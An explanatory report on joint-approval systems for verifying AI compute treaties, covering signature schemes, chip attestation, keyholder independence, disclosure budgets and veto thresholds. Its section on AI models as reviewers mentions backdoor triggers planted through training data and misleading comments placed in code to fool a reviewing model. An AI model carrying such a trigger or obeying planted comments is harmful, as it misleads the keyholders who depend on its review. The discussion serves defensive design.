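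These figures illustrate the growth rate, not how much computation the attack would need. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes the attack much worse than older ones that were already impractical. ML-DSA also keeps n at 256 and adds more blocks to increase security. Homomorphic encryption often uses much larger values of n, so an improved attack might threaten some threshold decryption schemes first.

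Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and none for quantum computers on unstructured lattices. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack but doesn't know whether they will threaten practical systems. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises current users to change nothing yet, though he thinks cryptographers should reassess the standards' key strengths. According to the joint statement of December 5, its findings are unrelated to these papers.

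Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a July attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another proposed signature scheme, which no production system uses. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attack exploits a hidden symmetry to reduce the problem to a lattice of roughly half the original dimension. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine signature candidates that NIST advanced to a third round in May.

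### NIST's threshold project

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published its first call for multi-party threshold schemes, to collect public reference material. Teams submitted 60 previews in three rounds, and the last round ended with talks in October. The NIST (2026) list includes FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA, threshold BLS, at least three versions of threshold ML-DSA and a few hash-based designs. It also includes Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK whose write-up is dated September 19, after the attack. Any weakness in a signature scheme is also present in its threshold version.

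The previews will be followed by full packages, each of which must include a technical specification, open-source code, an experimental evaluation and notes on patents. NIST has not yet set the deadlines. For now, parties that want a threshold ML-DSA signature can follow a NIST standard for checking the signature but not for making it jointly.

### Devices and their manufacturers

A signature requirement protects the data only if the device enforces it. Anyone who can make the device run other code can bypass the keyholders' approval without forging it.

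The manufacturer uses its root key to certify the key that each chip uses to sign its attestations. Someone who controlled the root key could certify a key of their own and sign attestations for a chip that doesn't exist. An ordinary computer could then pass as an enclave running the approved query, while its operator read the data or changed the answer.

The manufacturer usually also controls the chip's lowest layer of software. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of a study of flexHEG that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer alone can approve firmware, so in effect a 1-of-1 rule sits underneath the 4-of-5 rule. If the manufacturer is based in State A, State B has to trust the company and also trust State A not to compel it to sign something.

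Chip makers have generally signed attestations with elliptic curves or RSA, so the December findings could matter for attestations too. Replacing a key built into a chip is much harder than replacing a keyholder's key.

State B poses the opposite risk, because it has physical control of the machines in its own data centers. If it extracted a chip's attestation key, it could sign a false "no" to the query about 10^27 operations. In October 2025, academic researchers reported two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than about $1,000. Intel does not claim that its enclaves protect against such physical attacks, but a state under inspection would be well placed to carry them out.

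FlexHEG is meant to address both risks. Besides joint approval of updates, Petrie and Aarne call for an open design that outsiders, such as State B's engineers, can check for backdoors. The engineers would also need to examine finished chips to confirm that the factory followed the design.

The enclosure has to meet different standards for different uses. To verify past activity, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough if nobody can tamper with many devices without leaving evidence. Inspectors would still have to visit and look for that evidence. If the device must also enforce limits on future training, the enclosure should permanently disable the chip before an attacker can get around those limits.

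Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built flexHEG hardware into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the added parts from the chip.

The parties could also run each query on two machines from different manufacturers, one trusted by each state, and accept an answer only if both agree. An attacker would then have to compromise both machines to get a false answer accepted. This resembles Simmons's chain of authentication channels, in which each participant needs to trust only its own channel. But both machines would hold State B's data, so a backdoor in either one could leak it, and each additional manufacturer would add to that risk.

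### Errors in signing software

A programming error can undermine joint approval even when the mathematics is sound and the hardware is trustworthy. Howard and colleagues reduced this risk in CCF by writing a formal specification of how its nodes agree on the ledger and checking it with software. That work doesn't cover a constitution or query that the members write themselves.

Software that checks for joint approval can miscount signatures. In 2020, the maintainers of The Update Framework, which protects software updates, fixed such an error in version 0.12.2 of its Python implementation. The earlier code counted several signatures from one key as separate approvals, so someone with a single valid key could meet the threshold alone.

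More complicated protocols have had worse failures. In August 2023, the digital-asset company Fireblocks disclosed flaws, called BitForge, in implementations of three widely used threshold ECDSA protocols. An attacker could exploit them to recover a full private key. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers and other projects. Coinbase and ZenGo had applied fixes by the time of the disclosure. For two of the protocols, the general fix was to add missing checks on the participants' Paillier keys.

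FROST implementations have also had flaws. In February 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed one in the key-generation step of several libraries for FROST and threshold ECDSA that let a single dishonest participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to sign. State B could have used it to turn a 3-of-5 rule into a 4-of-5 rule, or to make signing impossible. The fix was to check the length of the list of commitments each participant publishes. Keyholders can also catch the problem by making a test signature with only three members before putting the key into any enclave.

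Each keyholder could reduce the damage from such errors by writing its own signing software from the public specification. A bug in State A's program would then be less likely to appear in State B's. Every data center has to apply the same rule, so the enclave's checking code is harder to diversify, and all five parties would need to review it.

| Assumption | Who must be trusted | What happens if it is false | Would anyone notice? |
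|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the signatures | The cryptographers who designed and tested the algorithm | An attacker can approve any change without the keyholders | Probably under a multisignature policy, if keyholders check the record; perhaps not with a threshold signature below 5-of-5 |
| No two queries share a hash | The hash function's designers and testers | Approval of one query also covers another | Only if someone compares the loaded code with the code the parties reviewed |
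| Key generation produced the agreed threshold | The authors of each keyholder's signing software | Signing takes more approvals than agreed, or becomes impossible | Yes, if the parties make a test signature |
| The chip runs only approved code | The manufacturer, and any government able to compel it | The device can leak data or give false answers | Probably not, since the attestation could look valid |
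| The data center's owner can't extract the chip's keys | The designers of the chip and its enclosure, and the inspectors | The owner can forge answers and attestations | Only if tampering leaves evidence and someone inspects the device |
| The enclave counts approvals correctly | The authors and reviewers of the checking code | Too few keyholders can change a query | Yes, if each approval is on record and someone recounts |

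## Whether the keyholders are independent and know what they approve

Joint approval can fail even if every signature is genuine and every device works as designed. An enclave can check that three different keys signed a query, but the signatures don't show whether one government directed all three signers, or whether any of them understood the code.

### Counting controllers instead of keys

Independent keyholders have separate control, interests and exposure to pressure. Control is separate if neither party can use the other's key and no outsider can use both. Interests are separate if the parties don't stand to gain from the same rule changes. Exposure to pressure is separate if nobody can make both sign, whether through the law, money or threats.

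If most members of the developers' association in the five-keyholder example need export licenses from State A, the association may sign whatever State A wants, even though it guards its own key. State A would then control two keys and, under a 3-of-5 rule, would need only one more signature.

The effective threshold is the smallest number of independent controllers who together command t keys. It can be found by ranking the controllers by how many keys each commands, then counting down from the top until their combined keys reach t. In this case, State A has two keys and the other three controllers have one each, so State A and any one of the others can reach the threshold of three, which makes the effective threshold two.

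| Rule | Five separate controllers | State A commands the association | State A commands the association and the civil-society body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Interests are harder to count because they change with the query. State A and the bloc of smaller states might both want to learn about State B's biological research, but the bloc might side with State B against a query aimed at small data centers. Joint approval is supposed to let through any query that enough parties want, so it isn't a flaw if some of them happen to agree on one. The danger arises when one party can count on another's signature regardless of the query.

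### Two agencies of one government

The effective threshold also depends on the threat. NIST traces the US government's key-escrow program to a directive that President Clinton issued on April 16, 1993. Its best-known product was the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key in two parts, which officials with legal authorization could obtain and combine to decrypt calls. The attorney general chose a division of the Treasury Department to hold one part and NIST, a Commerce Department agency, to hold the other.

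This 2-of-2 rule had an effective threshold of two against a burglar or a corrupt clerk, but only one against the executive branch, because both departments answered to the president. So did the attorney general, whose department employed many of the investigators who would ask for keys. Investigators normally needed a court order, but no court held part of a key, so the split gave judges no way to stop two agencies that ignored the procedure.

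According to *Key Escrow*, a history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the administration came to believe that much of the criticism arose because government agencies would hold the keys. NIST told the Senate that a working group was looking at alternative holders outside the Cabinet departments. Proposals that began in 1994 would have given spare keys to a government-approved "trusted third party". Such a company would have its own staff and vault, but it would need the government's permission to operate. The civil-society body in the five-keyholder example would depend on State A in the same way if State A licensed it or chose its director.

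### Two governments instead of two organizations

Apple dealt with pressure from governments more directly in its 2021 plan to detect known child abuse images in iCloud Photos. Apple couldn't inspect the source images behind its list because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only nongovernmental organization in the United States that may legally possess them. Apple (2021) therefore assumed that a list might contain unrelated images, by mistake or because someone had coerced the organization that compiled it.

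To limit this risk, Apple promised to use only entries submitted by child-safety organizations in at least two jurisdictions. A government that coerced every organization in its territory could not add an entry alone. Auditors could confirm, without seeing the images, that the final list contained only these shared entries. Apple's staff would also check low-resolution copies of the matching images before reporting anyone, but only after an account had reached a set number of matches, initially about 30.

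Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* replied that two governments could agree to put each other's non-CSAM images on their lists, perhaps through an alliance such as Five Eyes, which links the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries. A successful audit would show only that organizations in two countries were willing to include an image. This objection weakens Apple's rule, but the rule still helps because a government would have to find a partner and keep the arrangement secret. Rival states would therefore make better approvers than allies.

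Keyholders could approve a harmful change even if none of them colluded. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), whose authors include the security researchers Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, warns that someone could alter a genuine abuse image so that its fingerprint also matched a photo of a political protest. Honest organizations in two countries could both approve adding the altered image to the list, because the image they reviewed would belong there. Apple's staff might catch the resulting false matches, but that check depends on a single company, which a government could also pressure.

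The five keyholders could adopt Apple's way of counting. The enclave would require signatures from three jurisdictions instead of just three keys, so if the developers' association were registered in State A, its signature and State A's would count as one. Registration is a crude measure, though, because an association could register in a neutral country and still receive most of its money from State A. The parties would also need to disclose who funds each keyholder, who can dismiss its leaders and who runs the computers that store its key.

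### When one party controls the keys

Cryptocurrency companies have tested distributed approval with large sums at stake, and some of their worst losses began when people were wrong about who controlled the keys.

Ronin is a blockchain built by the game company Sky Mavis. Its bridge, which moves assets to and from the Ethereum blockchain, released funds once five of nine validators had signed. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, so a thief should have had to compromise at least one other organization as well. But in November 2021, during a surge in users, an organization called Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended that December, but according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), nobody revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022 could therefore obtain five signatures, and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked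 coin USDC.

The 5-of-9 rule worked as written, but its security depended on Axie DAO's signature requiring a decision by Axie DAO. Because it no longer did, the number of organizations needed to reach five signatures had fallen from two to one without any change to the rule. Automatic expiry of the permission to sign for Axie DAO would have prevented this, and a regular review of who could sign for whom might have too.

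Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five to keep the bridge running when some validators lagged behind the blockchain. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. If the five validators outside Sky Mavis all had separate controllers, any approval would then need Sky Mavis and four others. But Sky Mavis could also block every approval by itself.

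In its notice, the company blamed the small number of validators, and it planned to expand from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators would help only if other organizations ran them. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a company that ran ten and could sign for one more could still approve anything alone. The theft also went unnoticed for six days and was discovered only because a user could not make a withdrawal. A data leak might go unnoticed for longer, since the owner still has the data. The keyholders would need to compare every query the enclaves run with their own records of what they approved.

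Multichain, another bridge between blockchains, split its keys using multi-party computation. According to a claim by the Fantom Foundation, which had deposited assets there, Multichain's user agreement described the computers holding the key shares as "incapable of one-person control". In May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to a statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the people operating these computers then found they had lost access. All the servers had been running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the police also took his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

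On July 7, someone moved more than $127 million of assets out of the bridge. Fantom sued and won a default judgment. The High Court of Singapore's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) set the damages and the value of unreturned assets at about $2.19 million. Multichain did not take part in the case, so the facts in the judgment come mainly from Fantom, and the judge did not decide whether Fantom's allegations were true.

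If Multichain's own statement is right, splitting the key into shares gave it almost no protection. Whoever controlled the cloud account could interfere with every share, and one arrest was enough to stop everyone else from signing. The five keyholders could repeat this mistake without noticing. If three of them rented their signing servers from the same cloud company in State A, that company might be able to approve queries under a 3-of-5 rule, and State A might be able to compel it to do so. Each keyholder should keep its share on hardware in its own building, with backups that no other keyholder's government can seize.

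### What a signer needs to know

Independent keyholders can still approve the wrong thing. An approval is informed if the signer can determine what the code does and verify that the text it signs is the text it reviewed.

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit during what its staff believed was a routine transfer between two of its wallets. The wallet required multiple signatures, and the authorized signers approved the transaction. Bybit (2025) reported that the attack had masked the signing interface. In a post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), the company said that the screen displayed the correct address while the underlying instructions were different.

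The screens came from Safe{Wallet}, a separate service that Bybit used to manage approvals. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) traced the attack to a compromised computer belonging to a Safe{Wallet} developer. Outside researchers found no flaw in the code that counted the signatures. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* attributes the theft to a changed interface that deceived the signers. The approval process relied on the signers' screens to show what they were signing, and the screens did not. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same screens.

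Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that the signers probably had only one way to view the transaction. It recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the hash on the signing device. The five keyholders could do the same with queries. Each would save the file its experts had reviewed, calculate the file's hash with its own software and refuse to sign unless it matched the hash on the signing device.

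The keyholders would have to compare the whole hash. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal, and a tired official might check only the first four and the last four. Those eight characters contain 32 bits. An attacker could make trivial changes to a malicious query, such as adding spaces, until those characters matched. This would take about 4.3 billion attempts, which an ordinary computer could make in minutes.

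The hash should also cover everything that affects the result. If a query reads its compute limit from a separate settings file, anyone who can edit that file can change the query without a new approval. If the enclave runs a compiled program, each keyholder should compile the source code independently and check that the resulting program is identical. Trail of Bits also criticizes a setting in Bybit's wallet that let an approved transaction change the wallet's code. An enclave could avoid this by treating updates to its checking code as a separate kind of change, so that a request to renew a query could never replace the program that counts signatures.

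None of these checks shows whether the query is good. Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk note in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* that a security proof for multi-party computation doesn't stop the parties from running a computation that discloses too much. The paper proposes describing a system in three layers: what the cryptography guarantees, what honestly written software is expected to do, and what people decide. Analysts would then trace each piece of data back to its source.

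When they applied this method to Apple's plan, they found that small differences in wording mattered a lot. Apple might say that its system could reveal only abuse images, or only images that an NCMEC administrator had labeled as abuse images. The second statement leaves users dependent on the administrator. The biological query has the same ambiguity. It might seem to report only runs that used biological sequence data, but it actually reports runs that a classifier flags as having used such data. Whoever trains the classifier decides what the query reveals, so the keyholders would need to approve the classifier and its training data along with the code.

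Canetti and his coauthors also found a leak in Apple's plan that, to their knowledge, nobody had publicly discussed despite years of scrutiny. If Apple stored the photos using encryption that turns identical files into identical encrypted files, it could identify users with fewer matching images than the threshold. Reviewers who checked the matching protocol and the storage method separately might approve both, because the leak appears only when the two are considered together.

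### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

Queries can combine in the same way. Suppose a data center in State B reports that it hosted 41 large training runs last quarter. A second query asks for the same count without one client, a vaccine company, because the parties are considering a medical exemption. The answer is 38. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract to learn that the company made 3 runs, which they couldn't learn from either answer alone.

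Each approval could be reasonable by itself. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two groups of three could approve the queries with only one keyholder in common. A minimum group size of five wouldn't catch the problem either, because 41 and 38 are both well above it.

Checking each new query against every earlier one is still not enough. Three clients might have made 3, 9 and 8 runs. If the system reveals the total for each pair of clients, the answers are 12, 11 and 17. Any two of these totals leave all three clients' counts uncertain, but all three totals give the first client's count:

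(12 + 11 − 17) / 2 = 3

For exact totals, software can search for such combinations before the parties vote. It represents each query as a list of the clients it includes and tests whether adding and subtracting the lists can isolate one client. But the test can't account for what a recipient already knows. If State A had learned from other sources that the other clients together made 38 runs, the first answer alone would reveal that the vaccine company made 3.

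A shared disclosure budget would limit the total that all queries together can reveal about a data owner in a given period. Each query would use part of the budget, and the enclaves would refuse to answer once the budget ran out. Rowstron's cap of 40 questions is a simple version. But counting questions or bits doesn't measure how sensitive the answers are. For example, each of the two counts fits in 6 bits, so together they would use only 12 bits of an 80-bit budget.

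Differential privacy is a better measure for statistics. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing one training run changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. The ε values add up across queries, so two queries at ε = 0.5 use 1 from the privacy budget, even if different keyholders approved them.

The usual method for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 0.5, each count would typically be off by about 3, and the difference between the two counts by about 4. An observer could no longer be confident that the vaccine company made 3 runs, or any at all. Protecting all three of the company's runs as well as this method protects a single run would take three times as much noise.

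Noise works badly for the most important query, which is whether any run exceeded 10^27 operations. The answer can depend on a single run, and differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one run is in the data. At ε = 0.5, no method could be right more than about 62 percent of the time both when there was one violation and when there was none. The parties would need exact answers to compliance questions and could add noise only to background statistics. For exact answers, they could combine a cap with the software test for revealing combinations.

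A query that examines a trained model could also expose the training data. *Bugs in our Pockets* identified only one real defense as of 2021, which was to keep the model on a trusted server, watch the sequence of questions and cut off anyone who seemed to be extracting the data. A query budget could make that cutoff automatic, so no official would have to decide when a rival's questions had become suspicious.

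All the enclaves must share one budget. Otherwise, someone could ask the same question in each data center and use a fresh budget every time. Restarting an enclave from an old backup must not restore budget the parties have already spent. The system should also count answers to different recipients together, because the recipients can share them.

Sharing a budget creates a new source of conflict, because State A could propose enough trivial queries early in the year to exhaust the budget before anyone asked about State A's data centers. The parties could prevent this by giving each data owner a separate budget, reserving enough for the standing queries, and letting each keyholder sponsor an equal part of the rest. Raising the limit would be a rule change and should probably require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive query.

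### Reviewers with unequal expertise

State A might assign a national laboratory to examine a proposed query, while the civil-society body has one part-time programmer. That body could refuse every query it doesn't understand, sign queries without understanding them, or rely on State A's review. If it always relied on State A, its signature would not reflect an independent judgment, even though it held its own key.

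A 4-of-5 vote can give much less protection against flawed queries when the keyholders rely on the same reviewer. In a hypothetical case, each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing a hidden flaw, and each keyholder signs unless its reviewer finds one. If the reviewers work independently, at least four of them miss the flaw about 0.7 percent of the time, so a flawed query rarely passes. If all five keyholders rely on the same reviewer, it passes 20 percent of the time.

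The parties could pay into a common fund from which each keyholder hires its own reviewers. They could also make the queries easier to review by using a restricted programming language, which might allow a query to count, compare and add, but not to copy text or contact other computers. Reviewers could then run the query on made-up records with known answers, for example 300 invented runs of which 12 used biological data. These tests could still miss a deliberately hidden flaw that appeared only for one unusual project name. Baker and colleagues list a related task, checking the code that AI chips run when someone may have tried to disguise it, among the unsolved research problems in verification.

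### Queries that must stay secret

Some queries have to stay secret, just as a list of hazardous DNA sequences does. For instance, a query that looks for a particular method of hiding a training run would stop working once the data center's owner had read it.

State B can't give informed approval to a query it isn't allowed to read. It might let a trusted expert read the query in a sealed room and report only whether it stayed within agreed limits. This would protect the query from publication, but the expert would probably return to work for State B and remember the details.

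Delayed publication offers State B some protection. The other parties would publish a hash of the query at the start and release the full text after two years, when State B could confirm that it matched. State B could then prove any abuse of the system, though too late to prevent it. The other parties should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, or State B could guess likely queries and test each guess against the hash. *Bugs in our Pockets* similarly calls for making a scanning system's targets available to knowledgeable people who are willing to challenge them, with legal protection if the material itself is illegal.

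### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could give the civil-society body much of the technical help that State A gets from its laboratory. It could read a proposal within minutes, write test cases and compare the proposal with every query the parties have already approved. Software is well suited to the comparison because there are soon too many possible combinations for people to check by hand.

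Keyholders who use an AI model to review a proposed code change would have to ask who controls the model. If three of them used a model from one company in State A, that company could influence three votes. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a machine-learning scanner through specially prepared training examples, and a model that reviews code could have the same weakness. The proposal could also contain comments written to mislead the model. Using models from different developers would reduce these risks, but models trained on similar material may still miss the same flaws.

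Using the models to find problems is safer than using them to certify that there are none. For example, a model might report that a query reveals a client's name whenever a project title contains a certain character. The civil-society body's programmer can check this without trusting the model, by running the query on made-up data that includes such a title. If the model finds nothing, the programmer learns much less.

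A model could also review a query that State B may not read. The parties would run the model in an enclave and let it return only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the query exceeds the agreed limits, so State B would learn one bit about the query. State B couldn't confirm a favorable verdict by testing the query, so it would have to trust the model and the instructions that the parties gave it. State B should therefore help choose both, and the parties that can read the query should not use the same model as their only reviewer.

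## Vetoes, deadlock and what happens without agreement

Keyholders who fully understand a proposal may still refuse to sign it. Vetoes and deadlocks can each occur without the other. A party or group has a veto if it can stop a rule change by withholding approval. A deadlock occurs when no proposed change can gather enough approvals.

At 5-of-5, for example, State B can veto the query that lists which of its training runs used biological sequence data. But it might sign a version that reports only the number of those runs, so the veto could lead to an amendment. At 3-of-5, no single party has a veto, but the parties could deadlock over the compute limit. Suppose State A and the civil-society body want to lower it from 10^27 to 10^26 operations, State B and the developers' association want to raise it to 10^28, and the bloc of smaller states wants no change. Each proposal gets only two of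 the three signatures it needs, so the limit stays at 10^27.

### The price of a higher threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed the choice of threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Anyone who joins a group risks being harmed by rules that others impose. The expected harm falls as the threshold rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, where each member can refuse anything that would harm it. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement increase, steeply near unanimity, because each member knows that the others can't proceed without it and can hold out for concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and expected people to want higher thresholds for decisions that could do them serious harm.

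A simple calculation shows how quickly agreement becomes difficult. If each of the five keyholders independently approves a proposal with probability 0.8, the chances that it passes are:

5-of-5: 0.8⁵ = 0.33

4-of-5: 0.33 + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.74

3-of-5: 0.74 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94

The 5 counts the ways to choose one party that refuses, and the 10 counts the ways to choose two. If each party approves 80 percent of proposals, two-thirds of proposals fail under a 5-of-5 rule. To match the 74 percent success rate of a 4-of-5 rule, each party would have to approve 94 percent. With ten keyholders each approving 80 percent, a unanimity rule would pass only 11 percent of proposals.

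State B also has to consider the proposals it wants to fail. Suppose that for every useful proposal there is one harmful to State B, which State B always refuses and each of the other four parties approves half the time. A harmful proposal passes 31 percent of the time at 3-of-5, 6 percent at 4-of-5 and never at 5-of-5. If losing a useful change costs State B one unit and suffering a harmful one costs it H units, its expected cost for each pair of proposals is:

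3-of-5: 0.058 + 0.3125H

4-of-5: 0.263 + 0.0625H

5-of-5: 0.672

State B does best with a 3-of-5 rule if H is below about 0.8, with 4-of-5 if H is between 0.8 and 6.6, and with 5-of-5 if H is higher. These ranges leave out negotiating time, and counting it would favor the lower thresholds. A slightly inconvenient reporting date might have an H of 0.5, while a query that exposed a vaccine program might have an H of 50.

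The parties therefore have good reason to use more than one threshold. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to a whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a range the parties had already agreed on. The keyholders could, for instance, let any three of them set the compute limit anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27.

### When interests are correlated

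Real parties don't decide independently. Some proposals appeal to everyone, some parties usually vote together, and rivals may want opposite things. The table shows how this affects the chance that a proposal passes.

| How the parties vote | 5-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| The developers' association always votes with State A | 41% | 72% | 90% |
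| Half the proposals are easy and half are contentious | 44% | 70% | 88% |
| All five always vote together | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| States A and B never refuse the same proposal | 31% | 74% | 95% |
| State B always refuses | 0% | 41% | 82% |

In every row but the last, each party approves 80 percent of proposals overall. In the third row, each party approves easy proposals with probability 0.95 and contentious ones with probability 0.65. When parties tend to agree, they often refuse the same proposals, so more proposals pass under unanimity because fewer are blocked by a single party. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three refusals to block a proposal, and this happens more often when the parties refuse the same ones.

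The last row probably matters most for rival states. State B might approve every bug fix and every change to the reporting schedule but refuse every query about its own biological research. The overall passage rate would then be high even if the queries that the other parties cared about most never passed.

### Unanimity among a few major powers

The flexHEG proposal for AI chips favors unanimity for rule changes, provided that few parties have to agree. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG study, assume a small set of approvers, each a major state or bloc with real bargaining power. If all of them must sign, a new rule has to reflect a shared view of the danger, and no group can use the system to advance its own political goals. Smaller states might have little reason to cooperate with rules that the major powers set, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could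 act as one approver.

They acknowledge that unanimity is slow, which could be a serious problem when AI is developing quickly, and that it limits any tightening to what the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Suppose the lowest compute limits that five keyholders would accept are 10^24, 10^25, 10^25, 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. Starting from 10^27, the keyholders could lower the limit to 10^25 at 3-of-5 and to 10^26 at 4-of-5, but only to 5 × 10^26 at 5-of-5. Requiring a sixth party's approval as well could raise that last figure but never lower it.

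Under a 5-of-5 rule, the most secretive party can block any change to the verification queries that would reveal more, and the party that most wants the information can block any change that would reveal less. This makes the starting rules unusually important, and the parties may spend years arguing over them before anyone switches the system on.

The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority change the rules by vote. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might be powerful enough to negotiate a vote too. Aarne and Petrie object that the other voters could collude against one state, for example by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly there, either out of political hostility or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Major states would therefore try to negotiate enough votes to block changes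 alone, which would bring back the veto.

Aarne and Petrie also argue for majority rule on the grounds that being able to overrule one state could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. States might agree to this if none of them knew which would end up ahead. Such agreement seems most plausible early on, because once State A has a clear lead, it knows that it is the state most likely to be overruled.

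Aarne and Petrie make a small error in counting the votes a state needs for a veto. If k of n votes can pass a change, they say a veto takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. In the weighted scheme with nine shares and a threshold of seven, a state needs three shares for a veto, because if it held only two, the others would have exactly the seven they need. If a treaty used the wrong formula to allot votes, a state meant to have a veto would be one vote short.

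### Who gains from a refusal

The effect of a refusal depends on the fallback rule, which determines what the system does when the parties don't agree. Depending on this rule, withholding a signature can change the outcome a great deal or hardly at all.

| Fallback rule | Who gains by refusing a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rule | Parties that prefer the old rule | The rule may become obsolete |
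| Lock at expiry | Parties that can best manage without the system | One refusal can shut down the system for everyone |
| Let a smaller group extend the old rule | Parties that prefer the old rule, if enough others will extend it | A group might extend it secretly |
| Revert to a baseline ruleset | Parties that can live with the baseline | The baseline is difficult to design and repair |

If the old rule stays in force, State B can block a tighter compute limit without losing anything. Delay helps State B, because as AI training becomes more efficient, the old limit covers fewer of the runs that worry the others.

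A lock gives the advantage to whichever party needs the system least. With flexHEG chips, a lock could mean that the chips stop working. Suppose a shutdown would cost State A $10 billion a week and State B $1 billion, because State A depends more on the chips. State A would then make almost any concession worth less than $10 billion to avoid a week of shutdown, so State B could demand a large concession for signing an update that it had no objection to.

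If a system only answers queries, locking it stops the answers but not the training, so a party with something to hide would welcome the lock. The parties could reverse this incentive by agreeing to treat missing answers as evidence of a violation, or by requiring data centers to suspend large training runs until the answers resume. But without chips that can enforce such a suspension, the other parties would have to rely on sanctions or other outside pressure.

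The fallback can differ from rule to rule. The five keyholders could keep the query about 10^27 operations in force until they agreed on a replacement, but let the biological query lapse unless they renewed it. Each state would then have something to trade, because State B would gain from refusing to renew the biological query and State A would gain from refusing to drop the compute query.

### Rules that expire

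Expiry dates limit how long a data center's owner can avoid an unwelcome rule by not installing it. Petrie and Aarne point out that such delays don't matter if the chips only attest to past work, because each attestation identifies the rules the chip was applying. But if a rule is meant to limit what the owner can do, installation must be mandatory.

In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months, which an onboard clock measures. If the owner hasn't installed a new update by then, the chip locks. They suggest lifetimes of perhaps one month for the earliest versions, so that everyone installs bug fixes quickly, and longer ones once the software is stable. Lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI development sped up.

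Petrie and Aarne describe a variation in which the chip needs a regularly renewed license to keep running. Each license specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licenses reduce the delay but create more work for operators, especially in data centers kept off the internet for security. A data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, could deliver frequent licenses without letting data out. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. If it measured a license's duration by counting processor cycles, an owner could leave the chip idle and save up permitted computation for later.

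If every rule expires and every change needs unanimous approval, any approver can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie describe this as holding the entire system hostage. The threat grows as the deadline approaches. They propose letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them. One state could then still block a new rule, but could not shut down the chips by withholding its signature.

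The number of signatures needed for an extension also involves a trade-off. If any e of the five keyholders can extend a rule, then any 6 − e of them can block an extension. At e = 1, the chips would lock only if all five refused to extend, but any one party could extend the old rules secretly. At e = 4, a secret extension would take four dishonest parties, but any two could threaten to let the chips lock unless the others gave in. The problem is worse in a very small group. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make the same threat against the third.

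### Secret extensions and delayed updates

If one signature is enough to extend a rule, a state could secretly extend the old rule after agreeing to a stricter one. Suppose all five keyholders learn of a new danger and sign a stricter rule. State B installs it in the data centers that inspectors visit, but also signs an extension of the old rule and loads that extension onto chips elsewhere. Those chips have valid permission to continue under the old rule and cannot detect that a newer one exists.

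Aarne and Petrie consider several defenses, including a higher extension threshold. The chips could also prove remotely which version they are running. But State B could report that some chips had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data center, so missing proofs would not be enough to show that State B had cheated.

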